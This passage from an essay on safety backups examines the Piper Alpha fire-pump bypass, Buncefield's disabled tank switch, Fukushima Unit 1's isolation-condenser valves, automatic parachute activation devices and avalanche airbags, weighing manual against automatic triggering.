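According to Macleod and Richardson, crews on other platforms with the same hazard kept in close contact with the divers and overrode the automatic start only in the fairly rare periods when someone was working near an inlet. FABIG describes Piper Alpha's broader practice as fairly common on similar platforms. But the public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, which had better evidence, found it peculiar to Piper Alpha, according to Vielvoye (1990).

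A 1983 fire protection audit had recommended that Occidental end the practice, which went further than company policy required, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of the Cullen report. The crew was still following it five years later.

After the explosion, people tried to reach the pumps, but smoke and fire stopped them. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* adds that the access routes had no protection from fire. It was easy to notice the emergency and decide what to do, but manual activation failed because people could not reach the controls. The explosion that disabled the manual button on the Deepwater Horizon should still have triggered the deadman, whereas switching Piper Alpha's pumps to manual had removed their automatic start, leaving no backup when people could not reach them.

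### What the water might have done

The platform's own system put no water on the fires. However, it might not have worked well in automatic mode either, so the deaths cannot all be blamed on manual mode.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety reports that the pipes feeding the spray heads were badly corroded and that blockages had been a known problem since 1984. Tests in May 1988 found that about half the heads were blocked in the module where the fires were later most severe. Occidental had begun to replace the pipes, but the project was behind schedule. The Cullen inquiry concluded that even if the pumps had started, scale would have blocked a substantial number of heads.

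The blast may also have damaged the system. Paté-Cornell (1995), in *Managing Fire Risk Onboard Offshore Platforms*, writes that the pumps seem to have been damaged from the beginning. Lord Cullen went further in a later address reported by Energy Voice, saying that the deluge system had been "wrecked by the initial explosion". Macleod and Richardson say nobody knows whether the explosion broke the fire-water main or damaged the pump controls. Their caution seems right, because most of the physical evidence sank.

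If the system had survived, it would mainly have gained time. Water alone could not have put out the oil fires, but Macleod and Richardson think it might have cooled the steel and pipework enough to prevent or considerably delay the rupture of the first gas line. That line, which connected Piper Alpha to the Tartan platform, broke about 20 minutes after the first explosion. They think Piper Alpha was doomed from then on. The structural steel had no fireproofing, and management knew that a fire fed by a large pressurised supply could destroy it within 10 to 15 minutes.

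Other failures contributed to the deaths. Tartan and a third platform, Claymore, kept pumping oil for 40 minutes to an hour, and some of it flowed back onto Piper Alpha and fed the fire under the gas lines. Smoke made the helicopter deck unusable within about a minute. At least 81 people died in the accommodation block, where they had gone to await evacuation, as they had been trained to do, and nobody organised a way out. Manual mode removed a chance to slow the fire, but it is uncertain how good that chance was.

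### Buncefield's gauge and switch

The Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire stored fuel that arrived by pipeline. The official account, *Buncefield* (2011), is by the Competent Authority, made up of the two British regulators responsible for major industrial hazards. On the evening of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 began to fill with petrol. A gauge showed the level on a screen in the control room, with three alarms set at rising levels. Above these, an independent high-level switch was meant to sound a final alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

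At 3:05 the next morning, the gauge stuck. The screen showed a steady level while the tank kept filling, so none of the three alarms could sound. The supervisors usually relied on the alarms to know when to act. Their screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and Tank 912's window was at or near the back of a stack of windows. Bainbridge had wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but the steady reading looked the same as that of a tank that nobody was filling.

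The switch did not operate either, and petrol began to spill from the roof at 5:37, so the staff had about two and a half hours to notice the stuck gauge. The nuclear industry's time curves are of little use here because they are for crews who can already see signs of an abnormal event.

Waiting tanker drivers and people outside the depot noticed a white cloud of vapour and alerted the staff. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and the cloud exploded almost immediately. A spark from the pump probably ignited it, although so large a cloud could well have reached another source of ignition. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday morning. The fire lasted five days.

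The staff had almost no manual way to stop the flow. Their screen showed a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. To stop the pipeline filling Tank 912, they had to telephone another terminal or get someone to use a manual call point on a neighbouring site.

### The lever and the padlock

As the tank filled, its floating lid would rise and lift a hanging weight, which raised a magnet and tripped the switch. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had fitted a lever that moved the magnet directly, so that technicians could test the switch without filling the tank to a dangerous level.

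| Position of the lever | Effect on Tank 912's switch |
|---|---|
| Raised | Sets off the alarm, as a full tank would |
| Horizontal | Normal operation |
| Lowered | Disables the switch |

The lever had a lowered position because other customers used the same type of switch to detect a low level, and they tested it by lowering the lever. That position had no use on Tank 912. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal between tests, and without it the lever could drop under its own weight or a technician could leave it down.

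An earlier version of the switch had a small handle that rested in a slot, so it would probably have stayed in place without a padlock. TAV's redesign made the padlock essential, but the company did not make this clear to its customers. Staff at Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004, apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off. Elliott (2016), in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, writes that the technicians needed an instruction to replace the padlock after testing, to keep the lever from falling. The reason is as important as the instruction, because a technician who thinks the padlock only prevents tampering can sensibly decide that it is unnecessary on a fenced site.

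Regular tests did not reveal the problem, because each one began by raising the lever. That would set off the alarm even if the lever had been down for the past month. The switch would pass, and the technician could then leave it disabled again.

The earlier formula for latent faults assumed that testing causes no faults. Suppose instead that each test has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of leaving the switch disabled until the next test. The switch then fails on at least 20% of demands. Testing weekly instead of monthly would not lower this minimum, because each test that could restore the switch has the same 20% chance of leaving it disabled.

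The gauge and the switch were less independent than they looked. Motherwell maintained both, and the Competent Authority found that the weakness of each increased the site's reliance on the other. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. This removed only the symptom, and they did not always record the fault. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. He presumably assumed that the existing switch worked.

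### Disabled knowingly and unknowingly

The crew on Piper Alpha knew that the automatic start was off, and they had a good reason for it. People could therefore question the decision, as the 1983 audit did, and look for a narrower rule or some other protection while the divers were working. At Buncefield nobody knew they were running without the switch, so nobody could weigh the risk. An unnoticed failure is more dangerous in one respect, because people may rely on the missing protection when they decide how careful to be with the other layers.

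Knowing that protection is out of service does little good unless someone acts on it. The audit changed nothing on Piper Alpha, and a temporary precaution that applies most of the time soon becomes the normal way to run the plant. People at Buncefield also knew that protection was missing. By early April 2004, they knew that Tank 912's previous switch had failed, but they kept using the tank and did not fit a new switch until July. A neighbouring tank ran without a switch for at least nine months.

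Even when there is a good reason to disable a safety layer, its replacement may be inadequate. On Piper Alpha, the replacement was a person who had to reach the pumps during a fire. In Tempe, where Uber had switched off emergency braking in its test car, the driver had to notice a hazard and brake in time.

### Bypasses and the return to service

A bypass deliberately takes an automatic protection out of service, usually for maintenance, testing or the safety of people nearby. Banning bypasses would be impractical, because a fire pump that can injure a diver needs to stay off while the diver is beside its inlet. Designers can instead limit how much protection a bypass removes and make the bypass hard to forget.

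Limiting the bypass by place and time would have helped most on Piper Alpha. Suppose divers are in the water half the time but spend only 2% of that time within five metres of an inlet. Switching the pumps to manual for every dive makes the automatic start unavailable 50% of the time, while switching only when a diver is close to an inlet reduces that to 1%. If the inlets are far enough apart, crews could narrow the bypass further by switching only the pump nearest the diver.

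The rule used on other platforms required more communication and put divers at somewhat higher risk. Someone had to know where the divers were and switch the pump to manual before they approached, and that person would sometimes be late. But a mistake would injure a diver only if the pump also happened to start during that visit. The rule was probably still much safer overall.

Automatic return to service protects against people forgetting to end a bypass. For example, a timer can restore the protection after an hour unless someone renews the bypass. This works well for a tank switch, where restoring protection too early causes at most an unnecessary shutdown. It is riskier for a fire pump, because the timer might run out while a diver is still at the inlet. The system should therefore warn the diving supervisor first and leave enough time to move the diver away. If renewals are frequent,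 people may also start renewing the bypass without thinking about whether it is still needed.

On Tank 912, a spring that returned the lever to horizontal when released could have done the same job. The technician would then have had to hold the lever up throughout the test, and might have needed a second person to watch the alarm panel. This would also have given technicians a reason to tie the lever in place, so the spring would have needed a strong enough fixing, and the test would have had to be short enough that nobody bothered to tie the lever.

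A control room light showing that a pump is on manual or a test lever is out of position could help people who did not set the bypass, such as the next shift. The signal should come from a sensor on the device, because otherwise the display can give a false impression of protection, as Buncefield's unconnected stop button did. The extra sensors and wiring cost money and can also fail. A light would have been less useful on Piper Alpha, where the crew already knew the pumps were on manual and would have seen it lit for much of the year. A display makes bypasses easier to review, but someone with the authority to end them still has to do the review. Macleod and Richardson suggest that managers ask who may override an automatic system, how many overrides are in place today and whether each is still necessary.

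The best remedy for a test lever is a design that prevents the dangerous position. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal. The pin cost very little and did not depend on anyone understanding the padlock. Its main drawback is that the same switch can no longer serve as a low-level detector, so the manufacturer has to make separate versions and customers have to order the right one. The test is also still incomplete, because the lever moves the magnet directly and a technician can pass the switch without showing that the floating lid would lift the weight. Checking that would mean lifting the weight itself or filling the tank close to its limit, which takes more work and carries some risk.

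When a site cannot restore the protection quickly, for example because it is waiting for a new part, it has to provide another layer that is roughly as reliable or stop the hazardous activity. In the spring of 2004, stopping would have meant leaving Tank 912 out of use for about three months at a depot already short of storage space. That would have been expensive, which is a good reason to keep a spare switch in stock.

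## Fukushima Unit 1: cooling cut off by protective logic

At Unit 1 of the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan, the backup cooling started automatically after the earthquake of 11 March 2011 and worked well. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the plant's electrical rooms. When the battery power failed, a circuit meant to protect against a broken pipe signalled the cooling system's valves to close. The reactor overheated, and its building exploded the next day, probably from hydrogen released by the damaged fuel. Two neighbouring reactors also lost cooling, and more than 110,000 people had to leave their homes.

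Much of the evidence comes from the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, which the Japanese cabinet set up. Its chapter *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* describes almost minute by minute how staff of the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), responded.

### Cooling without pumps

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. An isolation condenser removes this heat when valves have cut the reactor off from its turbine. Unit 1 had two, called A and B. Each was a large tank of water with tubes running through it. Steam from the reactor flowed into the tubes, condensed, and ran back to the reactor as water, while the water in the tank boiled away into the open air. The condensed water was much denser than the steam, so gravity kept the loop moving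 without a pump, a process called natural circulation.

When the system is on standby, the steam line is open and the return line is closed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix A*. High pressure in the reactor opens a valve on the return line, and circulation begins. The tank holds enough water for about eight hours, or six according to TEPCO's own procedure.

The pipes carried radioactive steam out of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so a break outside it could have released steam into the building. Each of a condenser's two lines therefore had two isolation valves, one inside the containment and one outside. The inner valves had alternating-current (AC) motors, which withstand the heat and pressure of an accident better. The outer valves ran on direct current (DC) from batteries.

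To detect a break, sensors compared the pressure on the outside and inside of a bend in the pipe. Steam presses harder on the outside of a bend, and the difference grows when the steam flows faster, as it would towards a break. If the outside pressure rose above three times the inside pressure, a switch interrupted a current that normally flowed continuously, and the loss of that current closed all four valves.

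The valves were also designed to close if the detector lost power, since that stopped the current just as a broken pipe would. The closing signal also blocked the condenser's automatic start and stayed on until an operator pressed a reset button. But the valves' motors needed electricity, so a power failure could trigger the closing and then stop it partway.

### Starting and stopping by hand

The earthquake struck at 14:46 and cut off the plant's outside power. Unit 1 shut down automatically, and the loss of power closed the main steam valves to the turbine. Closing these valves was harmless here because the condensers could take over cooling the reactor, and both started at 14:52.

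The two condensers lowered the reactor's pressure from over 7 megapascals to about 4.5 in about 11 minutes. Water boils at roughly 287°C at the higher pressure and 259°C at the lower, so the reactor was cooling at around 150°C an hour. The plant's rules limited cooling to 55°C an hour because rapid cooling stresses the reactor vessel's thick steel. At 15:03 the operators stopped both condensers by closing the outer return valves. They left B off, and from 15:17 they opened and closed A's valve three times to hold the pressure between 6 and 7 megapascals.

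Accounts differ on why the operators first stopped the condensers. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), several operators told a parliamentary commission that they were checking for a leak because the pressure was falling so fast. The commission believed them and rejected TEPCO's explanation about the cooling rate. The regulator could not examine the testimony because the parliamentary library would not release it. The pressure record fits both explanations, and the operators may well have had both reasons.

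The operators last closed condenser A's return valve at 15:34. By about 15:37 the flood had stopped Unit 1's emergency generators, and it also disabled the battery supply. The operators had been repeatedly opening and closing the valve, and the power happened to fail while it was closed, so the condenser was already off.

### Where the valves stopped

The electrical equipment was in several rooms on different floors, and the water reached it at different times. The valves' final positions depended on the order in which the equipment failed. If a valve's motor lost power before the break detector did, the valve stayed open. If the detector lost power first, the valve began to close, which took up to about 20 seconds, or 30 by the Investigation Committee's figures. It stopped partway if its motor lost power during that time.

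| Valve | Location and motor supply | Just before the flood | The regulator's estimate after the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 4A | Inside, AC | Open | Unknown |
| 2A | Outside, battery | Open | Closed |
| 3A (return valve) | Outside, battery | Closed by operators | Closed |
| 1B and 4B | Inside, AC | Open | Very probably open |
| 2B | Outside, battery | Open | Closed |
| 3B (return valve) | Outside, battery | Closed by operators | Closed |

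The most important unknown is how far the inner valves, 1A and 4A, were open. Some battery power returned in the evening, and at 18:18 the operators opened 2A and 3A from the control room. That should have given condenser A a clear path for steam and water if 1A and 4A were fully open. If they were closed, nobody could open them without AC power, because their handwheels were inside the containment.

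TEPCO's electrical checks in April 2011 suggested that the inner valves were partly open. On 24 March the water returning from condenser A was about 135 to 142°C, compared with about 38°C in B, so something was probably flowing through A. But it cannot have carried much heat. Nobody had refilled A's tank, yet in October it was still 65% full, and its normal level is about 80%. The Investigation Committee concluded that the inner valves were probably only slightly open. The Science Council of Japan (2017) also estimated that the isolation valves had almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work after the flood.

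The parliamentary commission thought this explanation impossible. It argued that because AC power charges the batteries, the battery supply could not have failed while the inner valves still had AC power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority disagreed, because the charger feeds the battery circuits through a panel that a flood can disable without cutting AC power. The commission's own explanation was that the overheated fuel had reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which collected in the condenser's narrow tubes and stopped the circulation. TEPCO later listed this effect among the issues for further study.

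It's uncertain how much harm the closing logic did. The operators had already closed both return valves, and the outer valves on A opened again once battery power returned. The logic did lasting damage if it closed A's inner valves. If hydrogen was the main obstacle, most of the harm came from the hours without cooling before 18:18. People might have shortened those hours if they had known the condenser was off.

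### Hours of misjudgement

When the power failed, the lamps showing the valve positions went out. The operators could not remember whether they had last opened or closed A's return valve, and nobody considered that the other valves might have closed automatically. Their emergency procedures relied on working instruments and controls.

At 16:42 a water-level gauge briefly started working again. It showed the level in the reactor falling by 60 centimetres in 14 minutes. Engineers at the plant's emergency centre calculated at 17:15 that the top of the fuel would be uncovered in about an hour. The falling level was strong evidence that the condenser was not cooling the reactor, but nobody at the centre realised this. The operators did become suspicious and prepared a diesel fire pump as another way to get water into the reactor. They also went to check the condenser's tank, but turned back at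 17:50 when their radiation meter went off the scale.

None of the operators had ever seen the condenser run. Older colleagues had told some of them that it blew steam out of two vents in the side of the building with a roar. After opening the valves at 18:18, they went outside to look, but they could not see the vents. They saw a little steam above the roof, and then none. They worried that the condenser's tank was running dry and that uncooled steam might burst the pipes, so at 18:25 they closed the return valve again. At 21:30, having read that the tank should last for hours, they reopened it and heard a brief noise like escaping steam.

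The emergency centre learned that the valves had opened at 18:18 but apparently did not learn that one had closed seven minutes later. The shift supervisor recalled reporting that there was little steam and that the condenser might not be working. The person who took the call understood that the condenser was running and might need more water.

The fire pump could not push water into the reactor until relief valves had lowered the pressure, and opening those valves from the control room required batteries. The centre mistakenly believed that Unit 1 had cooling and was more worried about Unit 2, so it did not prepare to lower Unit 1's pressure that day. In its *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011), the Investigation Committee concluded that this misjudgement had delayed both water injection and the venting of the containment, but it did not claim that earlier action would have prevented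 the explosion.

The staff had some of the knowledge they needed. The people from TEPCO whom the committee later questioned all thought that containment isolation valves would close if they lost power. But under pressure, with six reactors to deal with, nobody at the emergency centre applied this to the condenser.

A backup needs a status indicator that people can trust during the emergency it is meant for. The valve position lamps could not show whether a valve was open once they had gone dark, and even working lamps would not have shown whether steam was flowing or whether hydrogen had blocked the tubes. A thermometer on the return pipe with its own battery and a safe place from which to see the vents would have been more useful.

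One of the reactor's pressure gauges needed no electricity. The Investigation Committee's *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* explains that water pressure bends a tube in the gauge, which moves a needle. Someone had to enter the reactor building to read it, and at 20:07 it showed about 7 megapascals. In the afternoon the condensers had lowered the pressure quickly, so this high reading was more evidence that they were not cooling the reactor.

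At 21:19 a water-level reading falsely reassured the staff that the fuel was still covered. That type of gauge compares the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a reference column of water outside the vessel. If heat boils water out of the reference column, the gauge reads too high. The committee thought the staff should not have trusted the reading after more than five hours with almost no cooling.

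### Safe for a pipe break, dangerous for cooling

Fail-safe has no definite meaning until someone says which hazard the system is supposed to be safe from.

| | Valves close | Valves stay open |
|---|---|---|
| **The pipe has broken** | The leak stops | Radioactive steam escapes and the reactor loses water |
| **The pipe is sound and the reactor needs the condenser** | The cooling stops | The cooling continues |

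The designers chose to close the valves when the detector lost power. To see when that makes sense, let p be the probability that the pipe has broken when the current stops. Let L be the harm from leaving a broken pipe open, and C the harm from cutting off a sound condenser. Closing is better on average when

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(L + C).

When the reactor has other cooling, C is small. If C is a thousandth of L (an invented figure), closing is right even if the probability of a break is only a little above 0.1%. But if a flood has disabled all other cooling, losing the condenser can destroy the reactor. If C equals L in that case, closing is right only if a break is more likely than not. When a flood has just submerged the electrical panels, a power failure explains the lost current much better than a broken pipe does. The Investigation Committee found no evidence of a break that would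 have stopped the condensers from working.

The valves could instead close only when a powered detector finds a break, and stay where they are if the detector loses power. But then they would not isolate a real break during a blackout. The designers could also require a second sign of a break, such as heat or steam near the pipe, much as the Deepwater Horizon's deadman required three conditions, but a flood could disable both sensors. Where the condenser may be the last source of cooling, leaving the valves where they are seems better, provided that people can still close them by hand from somewhere safe.

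The condenser was probably not the only system with this conflict. The reactors' relief valves used nitrogen pressure to open on command, and according to TEPCO, the nitrogen supply was designed to shut off when AC power failed. At Unit 3 on 13 March, operators tried to open these valves to lower the reactor pressure, but it did not fall. Each valve had a small reserve of nitrogen, so the shutoff may not have been the cause. TEPCO lists low nitrogen pressure and low voltage as possible explanations.

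### Thirty minutes and seventy-two hours

Nuclear regulators limit dependence on operators by requiring a grace period, a time during which the plant must stay safe without human action. German rules set this at 30 minutes for the accidents a plant is designed to withstand. The British regulator expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop within about 30 minutes. Designers can still let operators act sooner, but the safety case cannot depend on their doing so.

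The 30 minutes give a crew time to sort through the alarms, find the right procedure and check each other's conclusions. Estimates of human error are too rough to set an exact cut-off, so the figure is partly a convention. It also depends on the crew having working instruments. At Unit 1, the crew got its first useful water-level reading more than an hour after the power failed, and its first indication of the valves' positions after more than two and a half hours.

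A grace period also does not prevent people from interfering with a working system. The condensers started automatically, and the operators stopped them 11 minutes later. They had good reasons and still had power then, but a backup that cools too strongly to be left alone does not really provide a grace period. A smaller condenser, or a valve that could hold a steady partial flow, would have given them less reason to keep switching the cooling off.

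Passive reactors extend the period to about 72 hours by relying on gravity, natural circulation and stored water or gas, which need neither AC power nor operator action. In Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, water drains by gravity from a large tank above the containment and cools it. After three days, people can refill the tank with pumps.

Three days gives people time to bring in help after a disaster that has also damaged roads and power lines. At Fukushima, the staff had no spare batteries in the control rooms or the emergency centre, and by late afternoon they had found only four in contractors' offices and two in buses. Closed roads and heavy traffic made it hard to bring in larger ones. The reactor also becomes easier to cool, because three days after shutdown it produces less than half the heat it produced after one hour, so a modest pump may be enough.

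### What passive cooling still needs

Unit 1's condensers were largely passive too. They needed no pump, but they needed valves in the right positions, and their control logic needed electricity. Designers of passive systems can use valves that open when power fails, but then a false loss of power starts the cooling unnecessarily. Even without pumps, designers must also decide what should happen if a pipe breaks during the same power failure.

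The forces that drive natural circulation are small compared with those of a pump, so gas that would barely affect a pumped flow can collect in the tubes and slow or stop the circulation. An early start is important because the steam contains little hydrogen before the fuel overheats. If the condenser starts hours late, hydrogen may already have built up, partly because the condenser was not cooling the reactor. A vent can release the gas, but it adds another valve that has to open at the right time.

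Unit 1's tanks would also have needed refilling after six to ten hours, depending on the estimate, and the tubes could overheat and break if the water level fell below them. Larger tanks last longer but add a great deal of weight high in a building that may have to survive an earthquake. Because a passive backup seldom runs, its operators may not recognise whether it is working. Regular tests with the crew present would help, though they would cause some wear on the equipment and perhaps a few unplanned shutdowns.

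## Parachutes and avalanche airbags: triggered by hand or by device

Skydivers and skiers need their backup systems often enough for people to measure how often the systems work, whereas disasters like those at Macondo and Fukushima are too rare for that. A skydiver can open a reserve parachute by hand, and most skydivers also carry a small device that opens it if they do not. An avalanche airbag usually inflates only if its wearer pulls a handle.

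### How the device opens a reserve

A loop of cord holds the reserve parachute's container shut. The jumper can open the container by pulling the reserve handle, which removes a pin from the loop. An automatic activation device can open it independently by cutting the loop. Airtec's *CYPRES 2 User Guide* (2025) describes how one such device works.

The jumper switches the device on before the first jump of the day. It tests itself for 10 seconds, takes the air pressure on the ground as height zero, and then checks the pressure twice a minute to allow for changes in the weather. The jumper doesn't have to adjust it again unless the landing area is at a different height from the airfield, in which case they have to enter the difference. During the jump, a processor calculates the height and rate of descent from the air pressure. The standard model fires if the jumper is falling faster than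 35 metres a second at a height of about 225 metres. A piston then moves about 5 millimetres and drives a blade through the loop, after which the reserve still has to come out and inflate by itself.

At a typical freefall speed of about 50 metres a second, the jumper has four and a half seconds before impact when the device fires. *Malfunction, Malfunction, Malfunction* (Sitter, 2018) puts a jumper with no parachute open at 2,500 feet (about 760 metres) about 13 seconds from the ground, so the device waits roughly nine of those seconds. This delay gives the jumper the first chance to act. The F-16's automatic recovery system also waits until the last moment, for much the same reason.

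A second process in the unit monitors the first and switches the unit off if it finds an error, so the designers treated "off" as the safe state. This prevents a faulty unit from opening the reserve at a bad moment, for example when the jumper is beside the open door of an aircraft, but it leaves the jumper without the backup.

### Deaths with no parachute open in time

The United States Parachute Association (USPA) reviews each year's fatal accidents. According to Sitter's review, jumpers who opened no parachute, or opened one too low, accounted for 40% of US deaths from 1983 to 1987. Airtec's devices came into use in 1991. In 2017, one of 24 deaths fell into this category. The man had no device, and investigators suspected suicide. Crouch's *A Positive Direction* counts 2021 as the sixth year in a row in which no jumper died without opening a parachute, so USPA presumably reclassified the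 2017 case.

Sitter also credits better training and more dependable parachutes, and *The ground is the limit*, a Dutch study of 2.1 million jumps, attributes the general fall in deaths to equipment and a growing safety culture. But those improvements should have reduced other kinds of deaths too. US deaths averaged 34.1 a year in the 1980s, according to Parachutist's *Skydiving Fatalities Hit Historic Low*. If the 40% share held for the whole decade, about 14 people a year died without opening a parachute in time and about 20 died in other ways. In 2017 the figures were 1 and 23. The number of jumps had grown, so the risk per jump of dying in other ways probably fell too, but by much less.

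Faster parachutes complicate this comparison because they caused many new deaths on landing. Without landing deaths, the figures are still about 20 a year in the 1980s and 17 in 2017. The height at which people open their parachutes is a more serious confounder. Crouch credits both higher openings and the devices, and a higher opening gives more time to people who are late to open their parachutes. It does not help someone who is unconscious or has lost track of height.

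The international figures are consistent with this. According to McNulty (2025), *2024 ISC Safety Survey Report*, the share of deaths that seemed related to using or not using a device fell from 56–73% in 1993–95 to 11–24% in 2002–10, and was below 4% in every year from 2018 to 2024. McNulty warns against comparing years because different countries respond each time. The change in respondents alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop, but reviewers' judgement of what counts as related may also have changed.

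Reported rescues are more direct evidence. The 41 countries in the survey recorded 27 deaths in 2024 and 58 lives saved by devices. Some of those 58 people might have opened the reserve themselves a moment later, but even if only half would have died, the devices prevented about as many deaths as occurred. Airtec, a manufacturer, claims more than 5,100 saves since 1991 by its own count, and says no unit has ever failed to fire when the conditions were met. Its count excludes units that nobody had switched on.

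Survivors can now explain why they did not act. Sitter lists distraction, a lack of visual reference to the ground, trouble finding the handle and physical problems, which together affect most steps of the manual chain. Experience does not always prevent this. Skydive Mag's *No Pull Fatality* describes a current jumper with 4,000 jumps and no automatic device who seemed about to open his parachute but fell to the ground in a stable position. In 2017 a tandem instructor had a fatal heart attack in freefall. The device opened the reserve, and the student strapped to him had only a minor injury.

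### What automatic triggering costs

A device may fire too late for the reserve parachute to open fully. Crouch, in *A Record Low*, reports at least nine deaths in which the device fired but the reserve had only partly inflated at impact. Manufacturers had set the default firing height to the lowest at which a reserve can open fully if nothing goes wrong, but they have since let jumpers raise it.

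Raising the trigger height makes it more likely that both parachutes will open, because a jumper who opens the main parachute low may still be falling fast at that height. The two parachutes can then pull apart and dive at the ground. A student died after this happened in 2017. His main was slow to open, the device fired, and the main inflated at about 200 feet. He released it, but the reserve did not have enough height to recover. In a Canadian case in CSPA's *AIM Analysis* (2026), a jumper who had deliberately opened low also ended up with two open parachutes, but released the main and landed safely. USPA raised its minimum opening height from 2,000 to 2,500 feet when manufacturers made the trigger adjustable, which leaves some distance between the normal opening height and the trigger height.

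The device can also misread a fast landing as freefall. Some experienced jumpers turn sharply near the ground to build up speed. Parachutist's *Keep an Eye Out* (2022) describes a jumper who had made the same turn for more than ten years before he exceeded 35 metres a second below 225 metres, and the device opened his reserve as designed. He landed roughly but was unhurt. Airtec says that for decades nobody reached that speed under an open parachute, so the designers could assume that anyone descending that fast was in freefall until jumpers began to fly differently.

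One country in McNulty's survey broke down its twelve firings. Three saved lives, four happened in descending aircraft, and five happened while jumpers were already carrying out emergency procedures. These are too few cases to estimate a general rate, but they show why a count of firings would overstate the number of rescues.

A device also has no effect if nobody has switched it on. Sitter reports deaths of jumpers who were wearing one that was off. Manufacturers make the devices unobtrusive, which makes the switch easy to overlook. Sitter recommends including the switch in the equipment check before each jump.

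A device that relies on height and speed can react too late in some emergencies. If the main parachute opens badly and the jumper releases it, the device cannot fire until the jumper is falling fast again. From a slow descent, reaching 35 metres a second takes at least three and a half seconds. A reserve static line avoids this delay by connecting the main parachute to the reserve, so that releasing the main starts to open the reserve. In 2018 a very experienced jumper released a spinning main at about 1,000 feet and opened her reserve at about 200 feet, too low for it to inflate. She had no activation device, and although she usually used a static line, nobody had connected it for that jump. Crouch thinks the line would probably have saved her.

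### Different settings for different jumpers

Airtec sells models with different triggers, because a speed that is normal for one jumper may mean an emergency for another.

| Model | Fires above this rate of descent | Approximate height | Stops operating below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 35 m/s | 225 m | 40 m |
| Tandem | 35 m/s | 580 m | 40 m |
| Student | 13 m/s | 225 m in freefall, 300 m at slower speeds | 40 m |
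| Speed | 46 m/s | 225 m | 100 m |

The student model can respond to a partly opened parachute that would not trigger the expert model. But an aircraft can also descend faster than the student model's threshold of 13 metres a second, so Airtec recommends switching the unit off if a student is going to land with the plane, which someone can forget to do. The student model also raises its threshold to 20 metres a second after detecting a steady descent under an open parachute for more than 10 seconds, which reduces unwanted firings.

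The speed model would not have fired during the fast landing, but it does not protect against a malfunction in which the jumper falls at, say, 40 metres a second. Airtec warns that even this model's threshold may be too low for the most extreme landings, and tells people who attempt them to switch the unit off.

One version lets the user choose between the four settings. Because the wrong choice can be fatal, the user must complete the whole selection procedure twice in the same way before the setting changes. This is a sensible protection against accidental changes, but it does not prevent someone from deliberately choosing a setting that does not suit the jump, or from forgetting to change it back.

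### An airbag on a handle

An avalanche airbag is a large balloon folded into a backpack. Larger objects tend to rise towards the surface of moving snow, so an inflated bag makes its wearer less likely to end up with their head under the snow, which researchers call critical burial. The bag works only if it inflates while the avalanche is still moving.

Haegeli, Falk and colleagues (2014), in *The effectiveness of avalanche airbags*, analysed accidents in seven countries between 1994 and 2012. Darms and Zweifel (2015), one of whom co-authored the study, give more of the numbers in a presentation with the same title. The dataset contained 245 accidents with 424 victims, all in avalanches large enough to bury a person. The researchers compared airbag users with non-users in the 66 accidents that involved both, which had 223 victims. This makes the comparison fairer, because people in the same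 accident faced broadly similar snow and terrain. The researchers also adjusted for avalanche size and severe injuries.

| | Airbag inflated | No inflated airbag |
|---|---|---|
| Critically buried | 20% | 47% |
| Died if critically buried | 44% | 44% |
| Died if not critically buried | 3% | 3% |
| Died overall | 11% | 22% |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates is 4 to 18 percentage points, so an inflated bag very probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. According to the Utah Avalanche Center, an older claim of 97% effectiveness was misleading because it included people in small avalanches who would never have been buried, and because about 90% of people caught in avalanches survive without an airbag.

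In the complete dataset, 61 of 307 airbags (20%) did not inflate. Darms and Zweifel attribute 60% of these failures to the wearer not deploying the bag, 17% to the device, 12% to poor maintenance and 12% to the avalanche destroying the bag. Of all 307 airbags, then, about 12% failed because the wearer did not deploy them and about 3% because of the device. Manual triggering was the most common point of failure, at least in this dataset. The trigger also had to be armed beforehand, and in one Swiss accident the handle was not attached to the pack.

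Darms and Zweifel give a failure rate of 5% for professionals and 14% for others. They call these non-inflation rates, but both are below the overall rate of 20%, so they probably count only failures by the wearer. The gap suggests that practice helps, although professionals may also differ in their equipment and the avalanches they get caught in.

Better triggering would save fewer lives than these percentages might suggest. If people whose bags do not inflate die at the same rate as people without one, overall mortality for airbag users is

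0.8 × 11.1% + 0.2 × 22.2% ≈ 13.3%.

Eliminating every failure by the wearer would cut the share of airbags that do not inflate from 20% to about 8%, and mortality to about 12.0%. This would save a little over one more life for every 100 people caught. Most of the remaining deaths would occur even with an inflated airbag.

A radio trigger that lets a companion inflate the bag would help a wearer who cannot reach the handle, but the companion would have to be outside the avalanche, notice it and act within seconds. A fully automatic trigger would not need a companion, but it would have to distinguish an avalanche from a hard fall or a jump off a ledge. Skiers whose bags often inflated without an avalanche would probably start switching them off.

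### Whether users take more risk

A backup can lead people to accept more danger, which is called risk compensation. Darms and Zweifel calculate that being caught in an avalanche one size larger increases the risk of death by slightly more than an inflated airbag reduces it. On the scale they use, one size larger typically means about ten times as much snow. A skier who chose more dangerous terrain because of the airbag could therefore lose the whole benefit. So could a skier who stayed on similar slopes but got caught two thirds more often, which would cancel a reduction in mortality from 22.2% to 13.3%.

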